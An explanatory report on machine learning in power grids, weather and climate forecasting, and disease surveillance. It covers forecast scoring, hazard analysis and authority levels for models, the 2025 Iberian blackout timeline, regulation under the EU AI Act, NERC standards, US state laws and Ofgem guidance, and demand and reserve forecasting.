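# Machine learning in power grids, weather and climate modelling, and pandemic response: uses, failures and safety assurance

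## The three systems and the ideas needed to judge a model in them

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program derives a rule from data instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Grid operators use it to forecast electricity demand and speed up power flow calculations. Weather services run learned forecasting models alongside physical ones, climate scientists use learned models to imitate slower simulations, and health agencies have tried using them to spot outbreaks and decide who gets a scarce test. Most of the people whom a bad output would harm never see it. Safety assurance is the evidence and argument that a system's risk of harm is acceptably low in a stated use. How much assurance a model needs depends heavily on its authority level, which is the extent to which its output takes effect without a person's involvement.

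### Power grids

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generators have to produce what customers consume, plus losses, at every moment. Frequency, the rate at which the current alternates, shows whether supply and demand are in balance. It is 60 cycles per second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. Conventional generators on one grid spin in step. If customers draw more than the generators supply, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning rotors, which slow down, and frequency falls. A surplus speeds them up. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a reference document from the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, compares frequency to the water level in a tank that pumps fill and customers drain.

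Several mechanisms keep the grid's frequency steady, and they work at different speeds. When a large generator fails, the inertia of the remaining rotors slows the fall in frequency during the first dozen seconds. Governors, which work like the cruise control of a car, raise each plant's output without instruction from a control room and stop the fall within about a minute. They do not return the frequency to 60 hertz, so a central computer sends new settings to generators over the next one to ten minutes. Operators then spend anything from ten minutes to hours rebuilding reserves for the next failure. Losing a generator is a daily event, according to NERC. These timings determine whether a person can check a learned model's output before it takes effect. There is time to question a forecast of tomorrow's demand, but a model controlling the fastest responses would act before anyone could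 check its decision.

Frequency has to stay close to its set value. If it strays too far, plants disconnect to avoid damage, which removes more supply and can end in a widespread blackout, as NERC (2019) warned in a petition on frequency standards. The last resort is automatic load shedding, in which relays cut off blocks of customers to keep the rest supplied.

Voltage, loosely the electrical pressure that drives current through the lines, must also stay within a permitted band, but unlike frequency it differs from place to place. On 28 April 2025, excess voltage blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal. The briefing on the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, gives the sequence. Between 12:32:57 and 12:33:17, generators with a combined output of about 2,000 megawatts disconnected from the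 Spanish grid in three large steps. Voltage rose, which caused more generators to disconnect. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first step, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too. Load shedding started but could not help, because it corrects a shortage of power. Cutting off customers can even raise voltage further, since lightly loaded lines push it up. Spain had coils called shunt reactors that would have lowered the voltage, but only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32, and staff, who had to switch in the rest by hand, did not have time.

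Nobody can work out a response in 24 seconds, so operators arrange the grid beforehand to survive the next failure. The N-1 rule requires a grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single major component (N stands for the full set of components). For example, two parallel lines that can each carry 100 megawatts could together carry 200, but the N-1 rule limits them to a total of 100, because if one fails, the other must carry the whole flow. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) applies the rule to a list of possible failures, or contingencies, which each operator draws up and must simulate by computer at least every 15 minutes. In North America the interval for the equivalent assessment is 30 minutes, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre.

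A grid can therefore be at risk while still supplying every customer. The European regulation classes a system as in an "alert" state if all flows and voltages are within limits but one listed failure would push them out and the available remedies would not suffice. A learned model that proposes low-cost generator settings has to keep the grid within limits both in normal operation and after any listed failure, with the help of those remedies if needed. This requirement does not apply during switching or while operators prepare a remedy, and it covers simultaneous failures with a common cause only if the operator has listed them.

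### Weather and climate

A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere and steps it forward in time. A physics-based model does this by solving equations for air, heat and moisture. A learned model uses a rule fitted to decades of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The rule typically predicts the state of the atmosphere six or twelve hours ahead, and the program applies it repeatedly to forecast further. Small errors in the starting state grow with each step, which is why forecasts for particular days lose their value after a week or two.

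The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines a climate projection as the simulated response of the climate to a scenario of future emissions or concentrations, and the California Public Utilities Commission's *Reference Sheet of Climate Adaptation Terms* repeats this definition. A grid planner may be able to use a projection to estimate how many June days will pass 40 °C in a typical year of the 2060s if emissions follow a given path, but she can't use it to predict the weather on 3 June 2060. Seasonal forecasts fall between weather forecasts and climate projections because they start from a known state but can give only shifts in the odds.

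Developers can check a weather forecast the next day, thousands of times a year, but they must wait decades to check a climate projection, and the scenario it assumes may never happen. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem, specific to machine learning: the historical record contains only one run of the slow response to greenhouse gases, during which the various influences on climate changed together. A model that learns only from that record may pick up correlations that fail in a different climate. Physics-based models are an imperfect standard for judging learned ones, because they cannot be verified against an unobserved climate either and they disagree about how much warming to expect.

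### Disease surveillance

Health agencies know about infections only through reports. An infection is reported only if the infected person develops symptoms or has another reason to seek care, a clinician orders a test, the test comes back positive, and the laboratory or clinic sends the result on. Suppose 1,000 people catch a disease, half of them see a doctor, doctors test 40% of those, and the test detects 90% of infections. The agency counts 180 cases. If doctors start testing 80% of patients, the count doubles to 360 even though the disease has not spread further.

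The same steps take time. Someone infected on the first of the month may feel ill on the fifth, take a test on the seventh and enter the national figures on the twelfth, or later if there is a public holiday. Counts for the most recent days are therefore too low at first and rise as late reports arrive, and forecasters have to correct for this. An epidemic curve plotted by date of symptom onset also peaks earlier than one plotted by date of report, so it matters which date a table uses. A data vintage is a dataset as it stood on a given date, before later corrections. A model trained on final counts but run on first-day counts receives inputs that differ from its training data.

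Data on hospital admissions, deaths and virus traces in sewage avoid some of these gaps but have others. Deaths are better recorded than mild cases in most countries, but they occur weeks after infection. Sewage samples capture infections in people who never see a doctor, but they cannot show who is ill.

### Training, testing and distribution shift

Most models in these fields are trained by supervised learning, in which each example pairs an input with a known output. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the operator of most of the Texas grid, gives the simplest example, a straight line that predicts energy demand from factors such as temperature and time of day. A neural network fits a far more flexible curve for the same purpose. Developers fit the model on training data and measure its errors on separate test data, because a flexible model can reproduce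 its training examples almost perfectly and still fail on new ones. For data ordered in time, the test data should come from a later period, because a model trained on Tuesday's weather already has much of the information about Wednesday's.

A good test result supports using a model in conditions like those of the test. Distribution shift occurs when the data a model receives in use differs from its training data. Sometimes the inputs fall outside the range of the training data, as in a heatwave hotter than any on record. Other shifts are harder to detect because the inputs look ordinary, but their relationship to the predicted outcome has changed. For example, once many homes have solar panels, a bright afternoon that used to bring high demand from the grid brings low demand. Similarly, a new testing policy changes how many infections 180 reported cases represent. Forecasts can also cause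 a shift, as when a warning of rising infections persuades people to stay at home.

Weather forecasting offers concrete evidence of the first form. Beucler and colleagues report that learned models can do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes absent from their training data. The equations for the motion of air still hold at 50 °C, but a curve fitted only to lower temperatures has no data to constrain it there. The practical response is to state an operating range, the conditions in which a model has been shown to work, and to treat everything outside it as untested.

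### Forecast probabilities and how to score them

A single predicted number doesn't show how far off it might be, and it can be systematically misleading. Developers often train models to minimise squared error, which favours predicting the average of the plausible futures. If a storm may pass north or south of a city, the average is a weak storm spread over both tracks. An ensemble avoids this by using a set of forecasts, started from slightly different states or given different random inputs, whose spread expresses the uncertainty. If 10 of 50 forecasts include winds strong enough to shut down a wind farm, the forecast probability of such winds is 20%.

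That figure is trustworthy only if the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that forecast probabilities match observed frequencies. Across all the times the ensemble gives 20%, the shutdown should happen about one time in five. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful, because a forecaster who gives the long-run average frequency every day is calibrated but never shows which days are riskier.

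Evaluators therefore use proper scores, measures of forecast quality that are best, on average, when the forecaster states the true probabilities. For events that either happen or do not, the standard choice is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

A perfect Brier score is zero. Suppose there is one damaging storm in ten days, and a forecaster gives a 60% chance of a storm on the day it happens, 30% on one quiet day and 5% on each of the other eight. The squared gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.16, 0.09 and eight times 0.0025. They sum to 0.27, so the Brier score, which is their average, is 0.027. Forecasting 10% every day would have scored 0.09, and forecasting no storm every day would have scored 0.10. A model's score needs to be compared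 with simple forecasts like these because a low score can be easy to get. If an event happens once in a thousand days, a forecast that it will never happen scores 0.001 but is useless.

The score is proper because it squares the gap between forecast and outcome. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Without the squaring, the expected score would be *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*), which is smallest at *q* = 0 whenever *p* is below one half. A forecaster who thought a blackout 30% likely would then get the best expected score by stating 0%.

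Demand, wind speed and hospital admissions are quantities, and for these a forecaster may issue quantiles, such as a level that demand should stay below nine times out of ten. The quantile loss scores one of them. For a quantile at level *τ* with forecast *q* and outcome *y*, it is

*τ*(*y* − *q*) if *y* is at or above *q*, and (1 − *τ*)(*q* − *y*) if *y* is below *q*.

With *τ* = 0.9 and a forecast of 50 gigawatts, the loss is 1.8 if demand turns out to be 52 gigawatts and 0.2 if it is 48. A forecast that is too low is penalised nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the average loss is smallest when demand exceeds the forecast only a tenth of the time.

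The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges the whole forecast distribution at once. Let *F*(*x*) be the forecast probability that the quantity is at most *x*, and let *H*(*x*) be 0 for *x* below the actual outcome and 1 from there upward. Then

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − *H*(*x*))² d*x*

This amounts to adding up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. Lower is better, the score has the same units as the quantity being forecast, and for a forecast of a single value it reduces to the absolute error. Beucler and colleagues point out that developers often apply the CRPS to each variable or location separately, so a good score does not guarantee realistic patterns across them. A model might give the right odds of calm at each of twenty wind farms but badly misjudge the odds of calm at all twenty at once, which is the case a grid operator has to prepare for.

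### What the three systems share

The worst harm in all three systems comes from rare events, which provide little data for training a model. Ten years of hourly demand data cover about 87,600 hours, and a record heatwave may account for a few dozen of them. The Iberian blackout was the most severe in Europe for more than 20 years and the first of its kind, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, so no earlier European blackout could have provided a training example of that cascade. Influenza and COVID-19 have caused about five major pandemics since 1918, under very different conditions of medicine and travel. A high average score over ordinary days is weak evidence of how a model will perform in rare events, and its average can improve while its performance in those events gets worse.

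The people affected also cannot opt out of these systems. ERCOT manages the flow of power to more than 27 million customers, who must all use the same grid frequency. Someone in the path of a hurricane depends on the warning the weather service issues, and people in a district that an outbreak model overlooks may not learn that it went without tests. When shoppers ignore a bad recommendation, the shop soon notices. In these three systems such feedback is slow or absent, so the burden of proof falls on the organisation that wants to use the model.

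### Safety and security

Safety concerns harm from accidental causes, such as a broken sensor, a software fault or a heatwave outside the operating range, while security concerns harm from attack. Both can cause the same damage. For example, a demand forecast that is five gigawatts too low leaves the grid just as short whether a faulty thermometer or an intruder supplied the wrong temperature. Engineers can use maintenance records to estimate how often thermometers fail, but past frequencies are a poor guide to attacks because an intruder can pick the hour when reserves are lowest and change methods once a defence becomes known. A model that has passed every test against natural faults may still be easy to fool on purpose.

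Grid engineers use "security" in a different sense, which can mislead newcomers. The European Commission's regulation defines "operational security" as the transmission system's ability to stay in a normal state or return to one quickly, which is mostly safety as defined here. The regulation covers attacks separately, by requiring each operator to draw up a confidential plan against physical and cyber threats.

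## Deciding what a model may do and which rules apply

An organisation should decide what it would let a model do before it compares models. That decision depends far more on the model's function, meaning the job its output performs, than on the algorithm. The same neural network could draw a curve on a planner's screen, where a wrong value is a nuisance, or send commands to a circuit breaker, where the same wrong value could black out a town.

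A model can have one of four levels of authority. At the information level, staff see its output alongside other evidence, and nothing happens by default. At the recommendation level, the output names an action, which happens only if a person approves it. At the action-unless-vetoed level, the action goes ahead after a set time unless somebody stops it. At the automatic level, the action takes effect at once.

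Grid operators have described modest roles for machine learning in the control room. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on trials at the operator of a large grid in the eastern United States, says the technology's potential "will not be fully realized overnight" and lists five needs to meet before deploying it. In 2025, ERCOT described machine learning in real-time operation as decision support, which gives control-room operators insights and recommendations but leaves the decision to them.

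### From the possible harm to an authority level

The next step is what engineers call a hazard analysis. The team first states the model's function specifically enough to identify how it could fail. For example, "predict tomorrow's hourly demand so that schedulers can decide which plants to start" is specific enough, while "use AI to improve forecasting" is too vague. The team then works out what happens if the output is wrong, late or missing, because the harms can differ. A wrong demand forecast may leave too few plants running. If the forecast is missing, staff return to an older method, which is harmless as long as they have kept that method working.

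The team also needs to know how long staff have to correct a mistake. A person can prevent the harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time from output to harm.

Managers tend to underestimate the left-hand side, which they should measure with real staff on an ordinary night shift. Suppose an operator needs 10 seconds to notice an alarm, 60 to work out what it means and 20 to send a command. The veto then takes 90 seconds. A function that can do damage in 30 seconds has no human veto, whatever its designers intended. (Whether operators use a veto well when they do have time is a separate problem.)

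Finally, what a model may do should depend on whether staff can undo the action. Staff can often reclose a circuit breaker in seconds if the rest of the grid is intact, but nobody can reverse a cascade of disconnections. A scheduler who starts an unnecessary power plant wastes fuel but puts nobody at risk.

These answers narrow down how much authority the model should have. If staff have plenty of time and can easily undo the action, it may be acceptable to let the model act unless they veto it, even if it makes regular mistakes. If the harm is severe and permanent but slow to arrive, a person should approve each action. If a severe harm would arrive too fast for anyone to intervene, a veto is impossible, but that is not evidence that the model can be trusted to act alone. The organisation must then either let the model act automatically within limits that a separate, simpler mechanism enforces,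 or not use the model.

The table applies this reasoning to three functions.

| | Day-ahead demand forecast | Automatic line switching | Ranking of outbreak alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Predict tomorrow's demand so that schedulers can decide which plants to start | Open or close lines to relieve an overload | Order incoming alerts so that staff investigate the most serious first |
| Harm if wrong | Too low: thin reserves and, at worst, load shedding. Too high: wasted fuel | Power shifts to other lines, which may overload and disconnect in turn | Staff overlook a real outbreak or spend days on a false alarm |
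| Harm if late or missing | Small, if staff keep a simpler forecast running | The overload lasts until a relay disconnects the line | Staff read alerts in order of arrival and fall behind |
| Time to correct | Hours, but less for plants that start slowly | Seconds to minutes | Days, during which infections multiply |
| Can staff undo it? | Mostly, by starting fast plants or buying power at a higher price | A single switch, yes; a cascade, no | A false alarm, yes; infections during a delay, no |
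| Authority level | Action unless vetoed; recommendation outside the operating range | Recommendation if minutes remain; otherwise automatic, and only for switches that a physics-based calculation has cleared | Recommendation, with a safeguard for alerts low on the list |

The same function can need different levels of autonomy in different conditions. On an ordinary day, a demand forecast can go straight into the scheduling software, and a forecaster who disagrees can change it. Before a record heatwave, the forecast is outside its operating range, so a person should approve it before anyone uses it to schedule plants. For line switching, the appropriate level depends on the purpose. Operators have time to check each proposal when they rearrange lines in the morning to prepare for a busy evening, but they have no time when a line is already overheating.

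The alert ranking only sorts a list, but it also determines which alerts go unread when staff can't read them all. If 400 alerts arrive each day and staff can read 40, the other 360 go unread without anyone having approved that choice. For those alerts, the model's real authority level is automatic action, even if the procedure manual calls the ranking a recommendation. If infections double every three days, a week's delay in noticing an outbreak multiplies them by about five. Two inexpensive safeguards reduce this risk. Staff can read a random sample of low-ranked alerts each day, which also lets them estimate how often the model misses something serious. The agency can also set a fixed rule that some alerts, such as a cluster of suspected haemorrhagic fever, always go to a person.

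### The time available in the Iberian blackout

The official findings on the blackout of 28 April 2025 make it possible to check the time condition against a real failure. None of the causes ENTSO-E lists involves machine learning. Voltage on the Spanish grid began to climb at 12:32:00, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the investigators' final report. The first of three large disconnections came 57 seconds later. By 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal were losing synchronism with the rest of Europe, meaning that their generators were falling out of step with those across the border.

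An operator who noticed the first rise in voltage therefore had 79 seconds to act, and one who reacted to the first disconnection had 22. The 90-second veto in the example above would have failed in both cases. Even an operator who had already diagnosed the problem would have struggled in the second case, because sending the command would have taken 20 of the 22 seconds.

In the preceding half hour, operators had dealt with another hazard, two episodes between 12:03 and 12:22 in which power swung back and forth across the grid. Spanish and French operators followed their common protocol and damped the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. This worked, but it also reduced the load on the lines, which pushed the voltage up. Staff had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage dipped during the swings, so fewer were connected when it rose. A hazard analysis for line switching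 that considers only overloads would miss this side effect, and so would a learned model rewarded only for relieving overloads.

The speed of the collapse is a good argument for automation, but not necessarily for machine learning. Gouverneur's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal*, a slide presentation of the panel's findings, lists switching lines and reactors under manual voltage control, and the response of generators and power-electronic converters among the automatic methods. The panel advised grid operators to automate their shunt reactors. A controller that connects a reactor when voltage passes a threshold needs no training data, and engineers can test it across the whole range of voltages. The investigators described the solutions as already technically feasible.

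Nine months earlier, the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025) had reported that the reactors worked correctly, but that such static devices cannot make up for the dynamic voltage control that some power plants were required to provide. If so, faster reactors alone might not have prevented the blackout. The two accounts differ on the main weakness, but both imply that the missing response had to come from equipment already set to act.

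Other failures develop more slowly. According to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), the trouble began when a broken wire disconnected a 400-kilovolt line. Generation dropped unexpectedly a couple of minutes later, and overloads built up only after that. An operator might have had time to judge a recommended switch. A team that sets authority levels for line switching should therefore sort failures by speed, and cannot assume that the Iberian or the Czech timing is typical.

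### Which rules bind and which advise

The EU AI Act, the reliability standards for the North American grid, Montana's 2025 statute and New York's 2026 order are binding on those they cover. NERC's white paper and the guidance from Ofgem, Great Britain's energy regulator, are advisory. The principles for AI in industrial control published by cyber agencies of several allied countries are also advisory. Engineering standards such as IEC 61508 are compulsory only when a law, a regulator or a contract requires them.

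Older duties still apply alongside the new ones. A European grid operator that lets a learned model choose generator settings must still meet the N-1 rule, and it can't excuse a breach by blaming the software.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 sorts systems by intended purpose. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity and AI for the triage of emergency patients. Under the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a safety component is one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure would endanger people's health and safety or property.

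The Act's preamble supports a narrow reading of the wording about failure. Read literally, that wording could cover almost any model on a grid, because a bad enough demand forecast can end in load shedding. For critical infrastructure, the preamble describes safety components as systems, such as water pressure monitors, that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, describes the notion of a safety component as crucial for classification, calls for it to be targeted, and adds wording on when a component counts as fulfilling a safety function. Anyone classifying a system should use the amended definition.

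On this reading, software that automatically switches lines to prevent dangerous overloads is probably high-risk, while a demand forecast that helps schedulers find the cheapest set of plants probably is not. A forecast that directly sets how much reserve to hold against failures is harder to classify, and an operator would be wise to take legal advice before treating it as exempt.

Annex III does not list weather forecasting, so a general forecasting model is not high-risk even if a city relies on it to decide on an evacuation. It becomes high-risk if someone builds it into a protective function, such as automatically disconnecting power lines when it predicts dangerous winds. Under the Act, a company that changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A utility could take on these duties by connecting a purchased wind forecast to its switches.

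Epidemic forecasts also mostly fall outside Annex III, because models that predict a region's hospital admissions for the next week or rank outbreak alerts don't assess individuals. Annex III does cover a model that decides which emergency patient a doctor sees first. Under a separate entry, it probably also covers one that a public authority uses to judge whether particular people are eligible for health care. A model that allocates scarce tests could be covered if it ranks people rather than districts.

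Oddly, the Act imposes high-risk duties on triage software in one small hospital but not on a hurricane forecast whose failure could lead to thousands of deaths. Lawmakers classified systems by intended purpose because a developer can know that in advance, whereas nobody can list every decision that a public forecast will affect. The weather service or health agency then has to supply its own safety assurance without the Act's checklist.

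Most high-risk duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Providers must

- manage risks over the system's whole life and control the quality of its training and test data
- write technical documentation and instructions, and build in automatic logging
- design the system so that people can oversee it, override its output and stop it
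- reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The deployer, such as a grid operator or hospital that uses the system, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. If a high-risk system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the provider must report it within two days of learning of it. Oversight does not require someone to approve every action. For a function that works in seconds, staff would mainly decide when to switch the system on, watch how it performs and turn it off.

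None of these duties applies yet. Those for Annex III uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The duties for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including many medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. The law firm also cautions that the high-risk class covers only specified uses in sectors such as critical infrastructure.

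The delay may have effects after it ends, because under the 2024 text a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The Omnibus keeps a grace period and clarifies who benefits from it, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a briefing by the law firm Cuatrecasas. A private utility that installs a system in 2027 could therefore run it unchanged for years without meeting the new requirements.

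In 2025, large European companies had asked for a two-year pause, arguing that EU rules were unclear and overlapped. Digital-rights groups opposed the wider Omnibus package, saying it weakened protections that lawmakers had only just agreed. The companies' argument is somewhat persuasive for grid operators where existing grid regulation already requires simulation and testing. It is less persuasive for hospital triage, because a patient cannot tell that software has moved her down the queue.

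### Reliability standards and state laws in North America

In the United States, NERC's reliability standards are legally binding once the federal energy regulator approves them, and violations can lead to large fines. The standards set duties for functions such as balancing supply and demand, and these duties apply whether the software is hand-written or trained. The people who run the grid in real time must hold a NERC certificate, so a vendor cannot simply replace them with a model.

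The cybersecurity standards use a time test similar to the one in a hazard analysis, covering a digital device if its loss, degradation or misuse would harm the reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes. A computer that switches lines automatically would normally meet this test, but one that forecasts tomorrow's demand may not. The 15-minute limit makes sense for an intruder who wants an immediate effect, but it is less suitable for a learned model that drifts slowly out of calibration, because errors that build up over weeks can leave reserves just as thin.

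NERC's 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operation adds no requirements, so an auditor cannot penalise anyone for ignoring it. Operators can use it to frame questions for vendors. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, summarised the paper as a response to rapid growth in research and commercial products and to an increasingly complex grid.

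NERC's standards cover the high-voltage grid, while states make most of the rules for the local networks that deliver power to homes. Montana takes a light approach. The Montana Legislature's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), a section of the Right to Compute Act, requires an organisation to write a reasonable risk management policy when a critical AI system wholly or partly controls a critical facility. The policy must consider guidance such as the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute. However, the organisation has to develop the policy only after it deploys the system, when a hazard analysis can no longer affect the decision to install it.

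The Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025) was stricter when introduced. It called for an annual review and test of the policy, and for a fallback to let staff keep control of the facility without the AI system. It also required the ability to shut the system down and return to human control within a reasonable time. *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports that legislators removed the shutdown requirement and left only the risk management policy.

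The change fits the Act's main purpose of limiting the state's power to restrict computing. Under the Montana Legislature's *Definitions*, the state must show an interest of the highest order that it cannot serve by less restrictive means. The listed examples of such an interest include a risk management policy for AI-controlled infrastructure. Legislators therefore treated AI in infrastructure as more than an ordinary private matter, but they dropped the provision that would have mattered most in an emergency. A grid company in Montana would do well to adopt the deleted requirements voluntarily.

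New York has started by finding out what AI its utilities already use. On 17 September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their AI systems twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). Walton's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (2026) reported that the order covers gas, water and electric utilities. Companies already use AI to inspect facilities, model outages and serve customers. Officials accepted that AI may benefit customers, but regarded its failure or misconfiguration in critical infrastructure as a new category of risk. They also want to know which kind of AI each utility uses. This is sensible because a chatbot that invents facts and a forecast that misses a heatwave need different safeguards.

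The order requires disclosure but does not limit what a model may do. The commission intends to use the reports to decide what further regulation it needs. National Grid, one of the companies affected, said it would supply the inventory and already had policies and controls.

Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, have since asked their state's utility regulator for a similar inquiry. In WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026), Tong complains that officials know the utilities use AI but the public cannot find out how widely. In the petition, he and Coleman request details of each system, its level of human oversight and any outside vendors. A hazard analysis needs nearly the same information, so a utility that has done one could answer most of the petition from its files.

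### Ofgem's guidance

In a call for input, Ofgem (2024) reported that its initial review had found existing regulation adequate to capture the use of AI, though it saw value in guidance. The current version of that guidance, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), dates from 13 May 2026. It covers governance, risk and staff competence, with examples from the sector, and the 2026 update added a practice on explainability in proportion to the use. Ofgem encourages companies to adopt the guidance as good practice. They can depart from it, but their licence duties still apply.

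Energy UK (2025), the energy companies' trade association, objected that Ofgem's draft was too rigid for advice and asked it to replace "should be" with "could be" in the passages on good practice. One of its examples was the expectation that each organisation appoint an AI officer. It also questioned whether the recommended practices came from experience in the industry. Its worry is understandable because a small supplier that uses a chatbot has little need for the structure that suits a transmission company, and firms may treat a regulator's advice as an obligation anyway.

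Other respondents thought the draft covered too little. According to Ofgem's *AI in the energy sector guidance consultation*, they raised the responsibilities of third parties and unlicensed companies, and asked whether the regulatory framework suited AI at all. Ofgem replied that it had revised the guidance to address these points and would keep the framework under review. Third parties are the harder problem, because if an unlicensed software firm supplies the same forecast to ten licensed companies, Ofgem can act directly only against those ten. Licensed companies should therefore use their contracts to secure the test results and notice of model changes they need for their own safety assurance.

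### Functional-safety standards

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electrical and electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a machine before it injures someone. Engineers identify the hazard, decide how much the safety function must reduce the risk, and assign the function one of four safety integrity levels. For a function that acts only occasionally, level 1 permits an average probability of dangerous failure between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 each time the function has to act. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so level 3 permits between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

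Showing that a learned model meets these figures can take many trials. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, it passes *n* trials without failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a tester to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than *p*, this probability must be at most 0.05, which requires roughly 3/*p* trials without failure. Level 1 needs about 30 trials, and level 3 needs about 3,000. The trials must also resemble real emergencies, and no grid has thousands of examples of a type of cascade that first happened in Europe in 2025. Simulation can supply enough trials, but the result is then reliable only if the simulator is accurate.

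Engineers check conventional software by running trials, tracing each requirement to the code that implements it, and reviewing that code line by line. Tracing and line-by-line review do not work for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from thousands or millions of fitted numbers that correspond to no written requirement. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4.

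ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, suggests how to proceed without ruling out learned models. It contains guidance but no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. The report combines two classifications. The first is by use, and separates AI that makes decisions inside a safety function from AI that only helps engineers design the function or that is isolated from it. The second is by technology, and depends on whether existing safety standards can deal with the method fully, only with additional measures, or not at all.

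A deep neural network that switches lines on its own would combine the most demanding use with a technology that existing standards cannot fully cover. As an additional measure, engineers can place a conventional supervisor between the neural network and the breakers. The supervisor calculates the power flows that each proposed switch would produce and blocks the switch if any limit would be exceeded. Engineers can then apply IEC 61508 to the supervisor, which is small enough to review, and treat the neural network as an untrusted source of proposals. The supervisor can block a harmful command, but it has nothing to check if the neural network fails to propose a switch when a line is overloading, so a separate relay still has to disconnect the line.

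## Forecasting electricity demand, wind and solar output

Forecasting demand is the most established use of machine learning on the grid. Wind and solar output depends on the weather, so operators forecast it too and subtract it from demand. Other power plants, batteries and imports have to supply the remainder, called net demand.

### From weather and calendar to a forecast

A demand model's main inputs are the calendar, the weather forecast and recent demand. In *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*, De Vilmarest and Goude (2021) used a typical set for an area of roughly a million people: the hour, day of the week and time of year; forecasts of temperature, cloud, pressure and wind; and demand a week earlier and on the latest available day. They also included a running average of temperature, which helps because buildings warm up and cool down slowly. Errors in the weather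 forecast carry over into the demand forecast, so they first corrected the weather forecasts using their recent errors, which cut the average temperature error from 3.0 °C to 1.7 °C.

They then compared several types of model, fitting a separate one for each hour of the day. A linear regression adds up a straight-line effect for each input. A generalised additive model allows those effects to be smooth curves, so it can show demand rising in both cold and hot weather. A random forest averages many decision trees. In the two months before the pandemic disrupted demand, the average error was 20.7 MW for the additive model, 20.8 for the linear regression, 21.2 for a small neural network and 24.6 for the random forest. Average demand was about 1,100 MW, so all four were off by roughly 2%, and the choice of algorithm made little difference.

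Wind and solar forecasts need a further step that converts the weather forecast into a power forecast. The power in the wind rises with the cube of its speed, so a wind 10% stronger than forecast can raise a turbine's output by about a third, up to the turbine's maximum. Solar output depends on exactly where the clouds are, so satellite images help forecast the next few hours. Many forecasters use gradient-boosted trees for both wind and solar. This method adds small decision trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Some of the weather inputs can now also come from learned weather models.

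### From a forecast to reserve capacity

Operators hold reserve, which is capacity that can start or increase output at short notice, in case net demand exceeds the forecast. Suppose the forecast for 6 p.m. is 10,000 MW, and past errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero with a standard deviation of 200 MW. The operator schedules 10,000 MW of generation and holds 392 MW, or 1.96 standard deviations, in reserve. A normally distributed error exceeds that amount 2.5% of the time, so that is the chance of a shortage, leaving aside plant failures.

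If the standard deviation doubles to 400 MW and nobody notices, the same reserve covers only 0.98 standard deviations, and the chance of a shortage rises to about 16%. The operator would need 784 MW of reserve to bring it back to 2.5%. A bias can raise the risk as much, and in both cases each day's forecast still looks plausible. If the standard deviation stays at 200 MW but the forecast becomes 200 MW too low on average, the chance of a shortage is about 17%.

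Real errors seldom follow a bell curve exactly, and they are larger in some weather than in others, so many models forecast quantiles directly. An operator who has scheduled 10,000 MW needs 600 MW of reserve on a stormy evening when the 97.5% quantile of net demand is 10,600 MW, but only 250 MW on a calm evening when it is 10,250 MW. This saves money in calm weather without adding risk in storms if the quantiles are calibrated. If net demand actually exceeds the "97.5%" level one evening in ten, the reserve falls short four times as often as intended.

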